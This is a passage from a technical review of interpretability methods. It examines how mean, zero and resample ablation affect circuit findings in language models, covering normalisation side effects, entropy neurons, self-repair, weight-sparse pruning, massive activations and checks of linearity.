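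Of the three circuits, the one that withstood other replacements kept the largest share of its model's edges. Three circuits are too few to establish a pattern, but Senthil Kumar reports that ordinary circuits, found without changing the model's weights, are similarly sensitive when a comparable share of edges is ablated. The ordinary circuits that withstand other replacements generally keep most of the model. We would expect this if errors accumulate as more activations are replaced by their means.

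The adapter was trained on counterfactual values and never on means, which may have contributed to the failures in the table. The zeros are therefore evidence that a circuit's score may not carry over to a new replacement, but not that counterfactual ablation is the better test.

Ablating the circuit itself, with the rest of the model intact, appears to give results that depend less on the replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did this for six tasks in five models with zero ablation, then repeated the experiments with position-by-position means over altered prompts. The drops in accuracy under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits made of MLP neurons, depending on how the circuits were found.

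The study's conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation, but some of the numbers changed noticeably. One measure compares how much a task is damaged by ablating its own circuit and by ablating other tasks' circuits. For one set of neuron circuits, the average difference was 29.4 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.1 with mean ablation. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 19.9 to 32.2. A high correlation between the two methods' results doesn't show that either constant is a good choice, because both could exaggerate the importance of the same circuits.

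The number of ablated neurons may also matter. The circuits in the main comparison contain neurons that recur in at least half of the prompts. When the study raised this threshold to three quarters, the circuits became five to ten times smaller and the correlations rose to 0.98 and 0.97. This fits the idea that the replacement matters less when the researcher ablates fewer neurons, though many drops close to zero and a few large ones could also produce a high correlation.

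*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, October 2026) tests fixed sets of heads with eight combinations of replacement methods. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, each B or C. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changes how strongly Pythia-410M prefers one answer word over another. The removal score measures how much of this change disappears when the researchers ablate the selected heads. The recovery score measures how closely they can reproduce the change by giving those heads activations from prompts with the other number of Bs. A perfect score is 1 on both measures. When selecting heads, the researchers aimed for at least 0.85 on removal and 0.70 on recovery.

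The replacements included zeros, means, resampled activations and random values with the same means and covariances as the real ones. The lowest scores for each ordering of the symbols were:

| Order of the symbols | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Every set of heads missed the removal target under at least one combination, and two also missed the recovery target. But every score stayed above 0.5, so the finding that these heads matter doesn't depend on one replacement. Not all of the failures are due to changing the replacement, since the heads for the order with all Cs first had already scored only 0.66 on removal in a separate run at lower numerical precision.

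Li and colleagues kept the rest of the model active, so they did not test whether the heads could work as an isolated circuit. Two of their replacements are still useful for studying how the heads' values vary together. One takes the values for all selected heads from the same prompt, and the other draws a separate prompt for each head, which destroys the relationships between the values. The lowest scores alone are not enough to tell whether this difference mattered.

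### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with two Tracr models, tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a known program. Conmy and colleagues had used these models to test three circuit-search algorithms. They defined the correct circuit as the edges needed to preserve performance under zero ablation, but ran the algorithms with resampled activations.

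Some of the information the program needs is the same for every input. The supposedly correct circuit included the edges that carry this information because zero ablation destroys it. The algorithms used resampling, which preserves it, so nothing in their tests favored keeping those edges. Two of the algorithms also ablated nodes, although the correct circuit was a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues removed both mismatches, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

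The reader who had questioned mean ablation in the comments on the paper's post also argued that a sufficiently clear question determines the right ablation. To find out what it takes to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, researchers should use zero ablation. To measure typical behaviour over a set of inputs, they should average the outputs over replacements from that set. To study the worst case, they should look for the most damaging replacement. A co-author agreed and said the paper had meant this. Both sides therefore accept that a circuit's score is meaningful only together with a stated question. The commenter adds that researchers should settle the question first and derive the ablation from it.

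Zero ablation and a task mean can disagree without either being wrong when they are used to answer different questions. But methods used to answer the same question can also disagree. In the IOI test, small and large samples came from the same kind of prompts and gave different scores. To check whether the mean gives the right answer about typical behaviour, a researcher can compare the circuit's margin under the mean with its average margin over many resampled runs.

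## Normalisation layers, self-repair and circuits in weight-sparse models

Normalisation can cause part of the difference in score between an ablated circuit and the full model, though it belongs to no particular circuit. In GPT-2, Llama and most other current language models, every attention and MLP block normalises the residual stream before using it, and a final normalisation layer comes before the unembedding, the matrix that turns the stream into logits. These layers divide by the stream's size, so replacing one component's output also rescales everything else that later layers receive from the stream.

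LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, turns a vector x into

LN(x) = γ · (x − m) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

Here m and Var(x) are the mean and variance of the vector's coordinates, ε is a small constant, and γ and β contain a learned multiplier and offset for each coordinate. RMSNorm leaves out m and β. The divisor, or normalisation scale, is the only nonlinear part of both versions.

### How ablating one component amplifies the rest

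Suppose a component writes +3 or −3 in one direction, equally often, and the rest of the network always writes 4 in a perpendicular direction. For simplicity, suppose the normalisation layer divides by the vector's length.

| Component writes | Stream | Length | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| −3 | (−3, 4) | 5 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| 0 (the mean) | (0, 4) | 4 | (0, 1) |

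Mean ablation raises the second coordinate from 0.8 to 1 without changing the part of the network that writes it. If the right answer's logit is ten times this coordinate, it rises from 8 to 10. A researcher might conclude that the component directly suppresses the right answer, when it only writes in an unrelated direction. Resampling would leave the second coordinate at 0.8, because both natural values give the stream the same length.

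The mean has the smallest expected squared error of any constant in the component's own direction. The average normalised output is (0, 0.8), which has length 0.8, so the layer cannot output it, because every vector that leaves the layer has length 1. But if the component could write 3 in a third direction that does not affect later layers, the length before normalisation would be 5 again and the second coordinate would return to 0.8 after normalisation.

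Mean ablation usually shortens the stream. Let r be everything the rest of the network writes, A the component's activation and μ its mean. Then

E‖r + A‖² − E‖r + μ‖² = tr Cov(A) + 2 tr Cov(r, A)

The first term on the right is the component's total variance, which is 25 − 16 = 9 in the example. The second is positive if the component tends to vary in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Mean ablation removes both terms, while resampling removes only the second. The stream can grow longer under mean ablation only if the component mostly varies in the opposite direction to the rest.

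### Freezing the scale

Researchers can remove this effect by freezing the scale. They run the intact model, record the divisor of each normalisation layer at each token, and use the recorded values in the ablated run. In the example, the layer then divides (0, 4) by 5 and outputs (0, 0.8), which is the average of the natural outputs.

Freezing the scale makes normalisation linear on each input, but the mean may still not be the best constant, because the recorded scale may depend on the component. Suppose the component writes 0 or 3 equally often, and the scale is 4 when it writes 0 and 5 when it writes 3. The slope is then steeper when the component writes 0, so the constant with the smallest squared error is about 1.17, below the mean of 1.5.

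Some components may affect the output by changing the normalisation scale, and an ablation with frozen scales would miss this effect.

### Neurons that work through the scale

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies such components, called entropy neurons, which form a small group in the last MLP block. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights, but their output has little direct effect on the logits.

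The unembedding in GPT-2 small maps 768 coordinates to 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions contribute almost nothing directly to the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. An active entropy neuron increases the norm of the residual stream, which raises the normalisation scale and shrinks all the logits by nearly the same factor. If one token leads another by 3 logits, it has a probability of 95.3% when only those two are considered. Dividing the logits by 1.25 lowers this to 91.7% without changing the ranking of the tokens.

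To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons one at a time on 25,600 tokens of web text, first with the final scale free to change and then with it frozen, and recorded the average absolute change in loss. Freezing the scale made a large difference for six entropy neurons but no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The final normalisation accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. At 80%, an ablation that changes the loss by 0.10 with a free scale would change it by 0.02 with a frozen one.

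These percentages are one minus the ratio of the frozen effect to the free effect, so they aren't true shares of the total effect. Suppose that on some token a neuron's direct effect raises the loss by 0.3 and its effect through the scale lowers it by 0.2. The free effect is then 0.1 and the frozen effect is 0.3, so the formula gives −200%. Even so, the contrast with the random neurons is strong evidence that entropy neurons work through normalisation. A researcher who always froze the scale would miss most of what entropy neurons do in GPT-2 small.

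The average signed change in loss would also understate the role of entropy neurons. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very high losses when it is confidently wrong, so the two effects partly cancel. To isolate what the neuron does when it is active, Stolfo and colleagues lowered its activation to the mean only where it exceeded the mean. In 100-token passages that occur twice in a row, they set the neuron's activation during the second occurrence to its mean from the first. This reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, compared with up to 20% in ordinary text with short repeated phrases.

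The same study shows that a mean can preserve a signal. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, help to activate this neuron. When the experimenters forced the most important induction head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation during repetition fell from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its mean over repeated text reduced the activation only to about 8, because the mean still carried the information that text was being repeated, though not which tokens were repeated.

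Inserting the same mean into an input without repetition did little to activate the neuron. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that later layers may also require a second signal, like an AND gate. If so, the effect of a mean would depend on the context where the researcher inserts it.

### How much self-repair comes from normalisation

Entropy neurons change the normalisation scale as part of their usual function. Ablating a component can also change the scale as a side effect, which contributes to self-repair, where later parts of the network compensate for the ablated component. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small are the best-known example of self-repair.

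In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads in several models on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through other components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and replacing its output with one that has no direct effect lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

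They had expected later heads and MLP blocks to do nearly all of this. But some self-repair occurs even when only the final normalisation follows the head. This is the case in the last layer of Pythia models, where the attention and MLP blocks run side by side. Let S be the final scale before ablation and S′ the scale after it. The logit then changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

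where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation shortens the stream, S/S′ is greater than 1, and the first term amplifies whatever logit the model already had.

A 2% change in scale can hide almost two fifths of a head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

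Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. We would expect this order if resampling restores some of the lost length and the mean restores less. The percentages don't measure how large the changes were, and the results differ between heads. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct logit even when that head had supported it. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

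Across many layers and models, normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure comes from resample ablation on the same selection of tokens with large direct effects. Rushing and Nanda also limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, because the raw ratios were often extreme. They treat the result as a rough indication, partly because an average of 30% could mean that normalisation overcompensates on 30% of the tokens and does nothing on the others.

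The paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is not the same as a share of the direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 1 and later computation restores 0.6, including 0.3 from normalisation, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

Much of the remaining self-repair comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for a large share of this self-repair. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron, out of the 11,008 in the last MLP block, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensated on different prompts.

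This second mechanism could operate in an entirely linear network, since the neuron in the example subtracts 70% of what the head writes. Self-repair alone is therefore not evidence against mean ablation. The effect through normalisation, however, depends on a nonlinear step. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to limit this effect by freezing the normalisation scale or avoiding zero ablation.

### Backup heads under four replacement values

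*Conditional Co-Ablation*, a July 2026 study of the IOI circuit, tests whether a better constant could solve the problem of self-repair. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three primary name mover heads removes 2.52 of direct contributions to the margin between the right and the wrong name, but the margin falls only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight known backup heads contribute 1.11 more than before the ablation, and the other 133 heads together contribute 1.17 more.

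The study tried to find the eight backups among the 141 remaining heads in two ways. The first ranks the heads by how much ablating each one alone changes the output. The second, conditional ablation, ranks them by how much this effect grows once the three primary heads are ablated. The scores are AUROCs (AUC for short), so 0.5 is chance.

| Replacement | Head ablated alone | Conditional ablation |
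|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian noise with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The mean gives the best result in both columns, so the choice of replacement matters. But the worst conditional score is far above the best score for ablating heads alone. Changing the replacement improves the ranking from ablating heads alone by at most 0.15, while removing the primary heads first improves it by at least 0.22 for every replacement.

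In an idealised case, the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the primary heads work and 0 when they don't, and b is the backup's activation. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so replacing b with any value, including a constant found by training, can't reveal that the backup matters. The real backups aren't completely dormant in the intact model, which may be why single ablation does better than chance.

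Conditional ablation has an advantage in this comparison because the experimenters specify which heads are primary. When they instead removed sets of three other heads, matched to the primary heads in damage and depth, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The ranking also contains errors despite an AUC of 0.941. With zero ablation, the eight highest-ranked heads included only four of the eight known backups.

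When the study repeated the conditional ranking with frozen scales, using zero ablation, the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 81% of their growth in effect, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Normalisation therefore added noise to the ranking, but it was not the reason the backups mattered. The improvement might be smaller with mean ablation, which usually disturbs the scale less than zero ablation does.

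### Pruning weight-sparse models to their means

Ablating a single component can hide its role when others compensate. Searching for a circuit by ablating thousands of parts creates a related problem, because the search can exploit the side effects of ablation.

Gao and colleagues carried out such a search in November 2025 on weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which should make circuits easier to read. A node, the unit of analysis, is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single coordinate that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream.

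For each of their Python tasks, they trained a mask that keeps some nodes and fixes each of the others at its mean over the training data. They trained the mask to achieve a low task loss with few nodes, usually aiming for a loss of 0.15. The circuits from the weight-sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary models with the same overall performance. The circuit that determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

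Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as sufficient, because the task loss stays low when every other node is set to its mean, and necessary, because deleting the circuit's few nodes from the intact model severely harms performance.

They chose the mean over causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two requirements:

- If an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping one for the other must not affect performance.
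- If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, any value that the node takes on the training data must be an acceptable replacement.

Mean ablation tests a weaker form of the second requirement, because it uses only one value for each node. In early experiments, the full second requirement was much harder to satisfy. The circuits met the first requirement on some tasks but not all.

The developers of causal scrubbing object that mean ablation can produce unnatural activations, have unpredictable effects on performance, and remove variation that the model needs. Gao and colleagues reply to the first two objections that such errors should mostly make a circuit look worse, and that unnatural activations matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes. They address the third with the second half of their test, in which they delete the circuit. This should do little damage if the model's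 real mechanism lies outside the circuit.

The reply about unnatural activations is convincing for a circuit proposed before the test, but weaker for one found by a search. Even if ablation helps for only one in ten thousand sets of nodes, a search for low loss can still find one of those sets.

One of their circuits has support that doesn't depend on ablation. The circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and that unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment would make it close too many. Both errors occurred, and the first also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability.

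### A replication with zero ablation

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The tasks were a simplified version of IOI, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. Weight-sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and their circuits looked interpretable.

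Zero ablation gave smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss in all but one of the comparisons, so Drori used zeros from then on. On the pronoun task, the circuits had roughly 10 nodes with zero ablation and roughly 100 with mean ablation. A reader commented on Drori's post that this was surprising, because their own team had generally found the opposite. Nobody has established the reason. The models differed in size and training data, and zero ablation may also have benefited more from the amplification that occurs when the residual stream vector gets shorter.

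Drori then found four ways in which the circuits misrepresent the model.

The first involved a nonsense task. After "when rita went to the woods," the target word was "when", and after the same sentence about leo it was "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, so it typically gave the target word a probability of at least 95%. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore not enough to show that the model performs the computation. The real pronoun task needed only a third as many nodes, which is somewhat reassuring.

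Second, a circuit can lack an important part of the model's mechanism. In the original model, one head attends strongly to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit contains none of the nodes that determine where this head attends, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining nodes are active almost only on names.

Third, some nodes changed roles. One was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names in the pruned one. Another responded to the gender of the first name only after pruning, and a third detected questions only after pruning.

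Finally, circuits failed on prompts slightly different from those used to find them. In the IOI prompts that Drori used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The original model was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts with two people of the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender.

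### Pruning with frozen scales

Drori suspected that normalisation was helping the small circuits. Suppose the intact model's residual stream has length 50 before the final normalisation and contains 10 units pointing toward the right answer. After normalisation, the answer gets 10/50 = 0.2. A circuit that keeps only one of those ten units also gets 0.2 if its stream shrinks to length 5. With the scale frozen at 50, it would get 0.02.

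The measurements fit this explanation. The residual stream had a smaller norm in the pruned models, and when Drori froze all the normalisation scales at their values in the intact model, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. Some of the apparent simplicity of the original circuits therefore came from amplification.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On the simplified IOI task, it improved performance on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one. Drori warns that the training settings may have happened to suit one model better than the other, since all runs for a given model used the same settings.

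The circuits of Gao and colleagues may also compensate through the final logits. After pruning, the researchers fit a multiplier and an offset for these logits, because the pruned models' confidence is often badly off. They are unsure whether this step is justified in general. A multiplier of 10 would restore the 0.02 in the example to 0.2, so fitting the logits could undo the effect of freezing the scale.

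### Which of these failures would the mean share?

Drori ran the four tests with zero ablation, so they are not direct evidence about mean ablation. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with many more nodes. Whether the circuits would have been more faithful depends on what caused each failure.

The nonsense circuit seems to be a product of the search. The model represents the gender of names and is able to output "when" and "is", and pruning looks for any combination of nodes that connects them. Another commenter on the post, who had seen similar results when pruning a different kind of circuit, expects the same from zeros and means. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can pick ablations whose side effects cancel in just the right way. (The commenter's remedy is to ablate random or adversarially chosen subsets instead of everything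 outside the circuit.)

Mean ablation could also remove the attention pattern. A head attends equally to all tokens whenever its key vectors are the same at every position, and they are the same whether they are all fixed at one mean or at zero.

The failure on same-gender prompts comes mainly from the choice of pruning prompts. Both rules give the right answer on every prompt in the set Drori used, so a low loss on that set can't distinguish them, whichever constant fills the pruned nodes. Adding same-gender prompts to the set would penalise the wrong rule.

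The replacement value is most likely to explain the node that switched from positive on male names to negative on female names. Its activation is higher for male names in both models, so pruning may only have removed a fixed amount that other nodes add whenever a name occurs. A mean over prompts at the position of the name would keep that amount. Zero ablation removes it, and the mean over all training data, which Gao and colleagues use, would remove most of it. This explanation doesn't work for the two other nodes, because their activations at the relevant token did not carry the information in the original model.

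Drori selects circuits by their loss on the task's target words, as do Gao and colleagues. Comparing each circuit's predictions with those of the intact model would instead expose the nonsense circuit under either replacement. A circuit that confidently continues "when rita went to the woods," with "when" would score badly, unless the intact model did the same.

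## Components for which the mean does well, and how linear later layers are

Replacing an activation with its mean is safe when the activation hardly varies or when later layers respond to it almost linearly. Experiments on trained language models include a clear example of the first case, but the evidence for near-linear responses is more mixed.

### Huge activations that hardly vary

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a few numbers in the residual stream that are far larger than the others. When LLaMA2-7B reads a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 numbers in the stream are this large, and the largest is about 10,000 times the median. These large numbers always occur in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

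Sun and colleagues replaced only these values, at the layer where they first appear, with zero or with their means over 100 text sequences. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
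| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm.

The mean works here because the values are nearly the same on every input. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, which is 5.5% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation is 1.1% of the mean. The results don't show that later layers respond linearly. In LLaMA2-7B, zero is 18 standard deviations from the mean, so zero ablation would have about 330 times the squared error of mean ablation even if the response were perfectly linear.

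Later layers respond nonlinearly to the massive activations, because these supply nearly all of the stream's length at that token, and normalisation divides everything else there by that length. But the nonlinearity has little effect over such a narrow range. If the length varies by 5.5%, the average of 1/length is only about 0.3% higher than 1 divided by the average length.

Mean ablation correctly indicates that these values carry almost no information about the input, but the model still needs them. Sun and colleagues describe them as fixed biases and found that most attention in later layers goes to the tokens that contain them.

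The mean is safe only if the researcher inserts it where a massive activation occurs. Suppose the researcher computes one mean per position, and the first full stop is at position 12 in a tenth of the prompts. The mean at position 12 is then about 256, which is a tenth of the value required at a first full stop and over a thousand times the median at any other token. LLaMA2-13B avoids this problem because its massive activations occur only at the first token.

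The component that produces a massive activation may also be unsafe to mean-ablate. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues found that a single coordinate in the input to one MLP block determines whether a token develops massive activations. They appear when this coordinate is large enough (or, in some models, small enough). Replacing the coordinate with its mean over all tokens would probably put it on the side where massive activations don't appear, removing them from the few tokens that have them. The issue isn't limited to older models, since *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes massive activations in Gemma 3 that exceed the range of a common 16-bit number format.

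### Relations that a linear map can decode

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model's later layers behave like a linear map when it recalls a fact. In "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is Miles Davis and the answer is "trumpet". Let s be the residual stream at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and F(s) the final-layer stream from which the model predicts the answer. For each relation, such as "plays the instrument", they approximated

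F(s) ≈ βWs + b

They estimated W and b from the slopes and outputs on eight examples, then checked how often the linear map gave the same top token as the model on other subjects. They counted only facts the model gets right.

The main model was GPT-J, which has about six billion parameters. For 48% of the 47 relations, the map agreed with the model on a majority of subjects. For some other relations, it almost always failed. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method tested reproduced more than 6% of those answers.

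Where the approximation holds, the mean should work as researchers intend, because the output at the average of the musicians' activations would be the average of the outputs for individual musicians, a blend of the vectors for "trumpet", "guitar" and other instruments. The same W also applies to every subject, so the slope would not vary with the activation. But Hernandez and colleagues did not test mean ablation, and agreement on the top token is a loose criterion. The final normalisation and softmax, which are nonlinear, also come after F(s).

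The need for the factor β suggests that the response is not quite linear. Without it, the map underestimated how much the output changes between subjects, and for GPT-J the paper sets β to 2.25. The slope at a real activation was therefore less than half that of the line that worked best. The paper names normalisation, which doesn't pass on changes in scale, as a limitation of the method. A response that is flatter near real activations than between them would also make the map underestimate the change.

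### Flat stretches and an average between clusters

Janiak and colleagues observed such a response directly. On the path between two dissimilar prompts, the output stayed flat, jumped, then stayed flat again.

The Jensen gap can be large when the mean lies between two clusters of activations. Suppose 70% of activations are in a cluster where the output is 0, 30% are in one where it is 1, and the output jumps from 0 to 1 halfway between them. The mean activation is 30% of the way from the larger cluster to the smaller one, so the output there is 0, although the average output is 0.3.

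| Replacement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 |
| One resampled activation | 0.42 |
| Constant on the jump where the output is 0.3 | 0.21 |

Mean ablation has no effect on the 70% of prompts in the larger cluster and completely changes the output on the other 30%. If the clusters were equally large, the mean would be right at the jump, and a small error in estimating the mean could greatly change the output.

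Janiak and colleagues also found that counting the neurons that cross their thresholds can't predict the jump, so one has to measure the output. Along a path with a single jump, hundreds or thousands of neuron inputs in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign.

These experiments replaced the whole residual stream, mostly after the first layer. Replacing the whole stream is a much larger change than replacing one head's output. In Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother when the replacement came after layer 7, though a clear jump remained.

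Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found flat stretches in six newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had reported Gemma as an exception, but the two studies used different methods. The later study rotated each activation toward a chosen direction and kept its length constant.

It also found that the response depends on the direction of the change. Some directions represented a concept such as gender or wealth and were computed as the difference between average activations on matched prompts. A change along an even mixture of two such directions had to be larger than a change along either one alone to have the same effect. By the study's fitted formula, it had to be about 5% larger if the model is equally sensitive to both concepts. Random directions showed no such difference.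 A test with random noise may therefore misjudge how a model responds to a move toward the mean.

The output may also be more sensitive to small errors at the mean than at a real activation, which sits in a flat region where small changes have little effect. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder and found no such regions around them. Their artificial activations were not averages, so it is a guess that the mean behaves the same way.

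### Gradient estimates and GPT-2 without normalisation

Attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, relies on the response being nearly linear. It multiplies the slope at the original activation by the size of the change. For mean ablation, the estimate is

∇f(A) · (μ − A)

where ∇f(A) contains the slopes of the output with respect to each coordinate of A. One backward pass gives the slopes for every component, so the method needs far less compute than ablating components one by one. If the response is a straight line, the estimate is exact. If A is on a flat stretch, the slopes are near zero and the estimate is too, even if the output jumps before the activation reaches the mean. Li and Janson object to gradient-based measures of importance for this reason: a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an activation.

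Researchers had long suspected that normalisation caused much of the error. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the input-dependent divisor with a fixed average in one normalisation layer at a time, and briefly trained the model after each replacement to let it adapt. On text filtered to resemble the training data, the final loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's.

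They then compared attribution patching with the true effects of patching on 480 IOI prompts, replacing the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 small. The control was a second copy of the model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation. Removing normalisation did not make the estimates more accurate. The average improvement across layers was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), where a positive number would mean a smaller error.

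Normalisation is therefore probably not the main source of error in this test, which leaves attention and the MLP blocks as the likelier sources. The test covers only one task and replaces the whole stream. The extra training may also have changed how nonlinear the remaining steps are.

Removing normalisation did fix a different estimate, direct logit attribution, which calculates a head's direct effect on the logits by treating the final normalisation scale as constant. In the original GPT-2 small, its average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. Without normalisation the error was necessarily zero, because everything between the final residual stream and the logits is then linear.

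Mean-ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without normalisation, though extra training alone had already weakened the effect. In the original model, the residual stream at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600. Without normalisation it stays between about 300 and 500, so huge values at the first token seem to depend on normalisation.

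### Effects that change with the rest of the prompt

Gradient estimates compare a slope at one point with the effect of a larger change on the same prompt. The same change can also have different effects on different prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this when they measured interactions between each head and the rest of GPT-2 small.

Swapping the strongest name mover head's activation on an IOI prompt for its activation on a prompt with unrelated names changed the margin between the right and wrong name by 0.29 when the rest of the network ran on the IOI prompt. The same swap changed the margin by 2.58, almost nine times as much, when the rest of the network ran on the prompt with unrelated names.

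They also moved the activations of six heads from one value to the other in steps. The interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They prove a bound that helps to explain this:

|interaction| ≤ ‖change in the head‖ × ‖change in its surroundings‖ × largest curvature

The curvature is the largest size of the matrix of second derivatives in the region between the four combinations of head and surroundings. The bound is small when the two prompts produce similar activations. In a subject-verb agreement task where the prompts differ in one word, the two ways of measuring a head's effect ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For IOI prompts with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

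If the output were linear in both settings but with different slopes, the difference between the two outputs would grow steadily with distance. Steady growth doesn't prove that the outputs are linear, because the difference between two curves with the same bend would also be linear.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction between two real prompts, and no prompt produces the mean, so they did not measure interactions for mean ablation. Their results still make it less plausible that a head's slope is the same on every prompt, at least when the prompts differ substantially.

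They also found almost no interaction in 99 of 129 Tracr models, whose weights come from known programs. A method that works on these models may not have been tested on the kind of nonlinearity that occurs in trained language models.

### A check for one component

A researcher can test directly whether the mean is suitable for a given component:

1. Choose an output that can rise or fall, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Draw about 100 activations from the reference distribution and average them to get μ.
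2. On each test prompt, replace the component's activation A with (1 − t)A + tμ, for t = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and plot the output.
3. Draw a straight line between the outputs at t = 0 and t = 1, and record the largest distance between the curve and the line.
4. On the same prompt, insert each of the 100 activations in turn and average the outputs. Subtract the output at μ.

The difference in step 4 is the Jensen gap for that prompt. If the output is linear in the component, the gap is exactly zero even with a small sample, because μ is the average of the same 100 activations. Both measurements should be compared with the typical size of the change the ablation causes.

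KL divergence is a poor output for the plot because, close to the original activation, it grows with the square of the change. Its curve therefore starts flat even when the logits respond linearly. If it stayed quadratic along the whole path, the first tenth would produce only 1% of the final value. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) plotted KL divergence against the size of a change to the residual stream.

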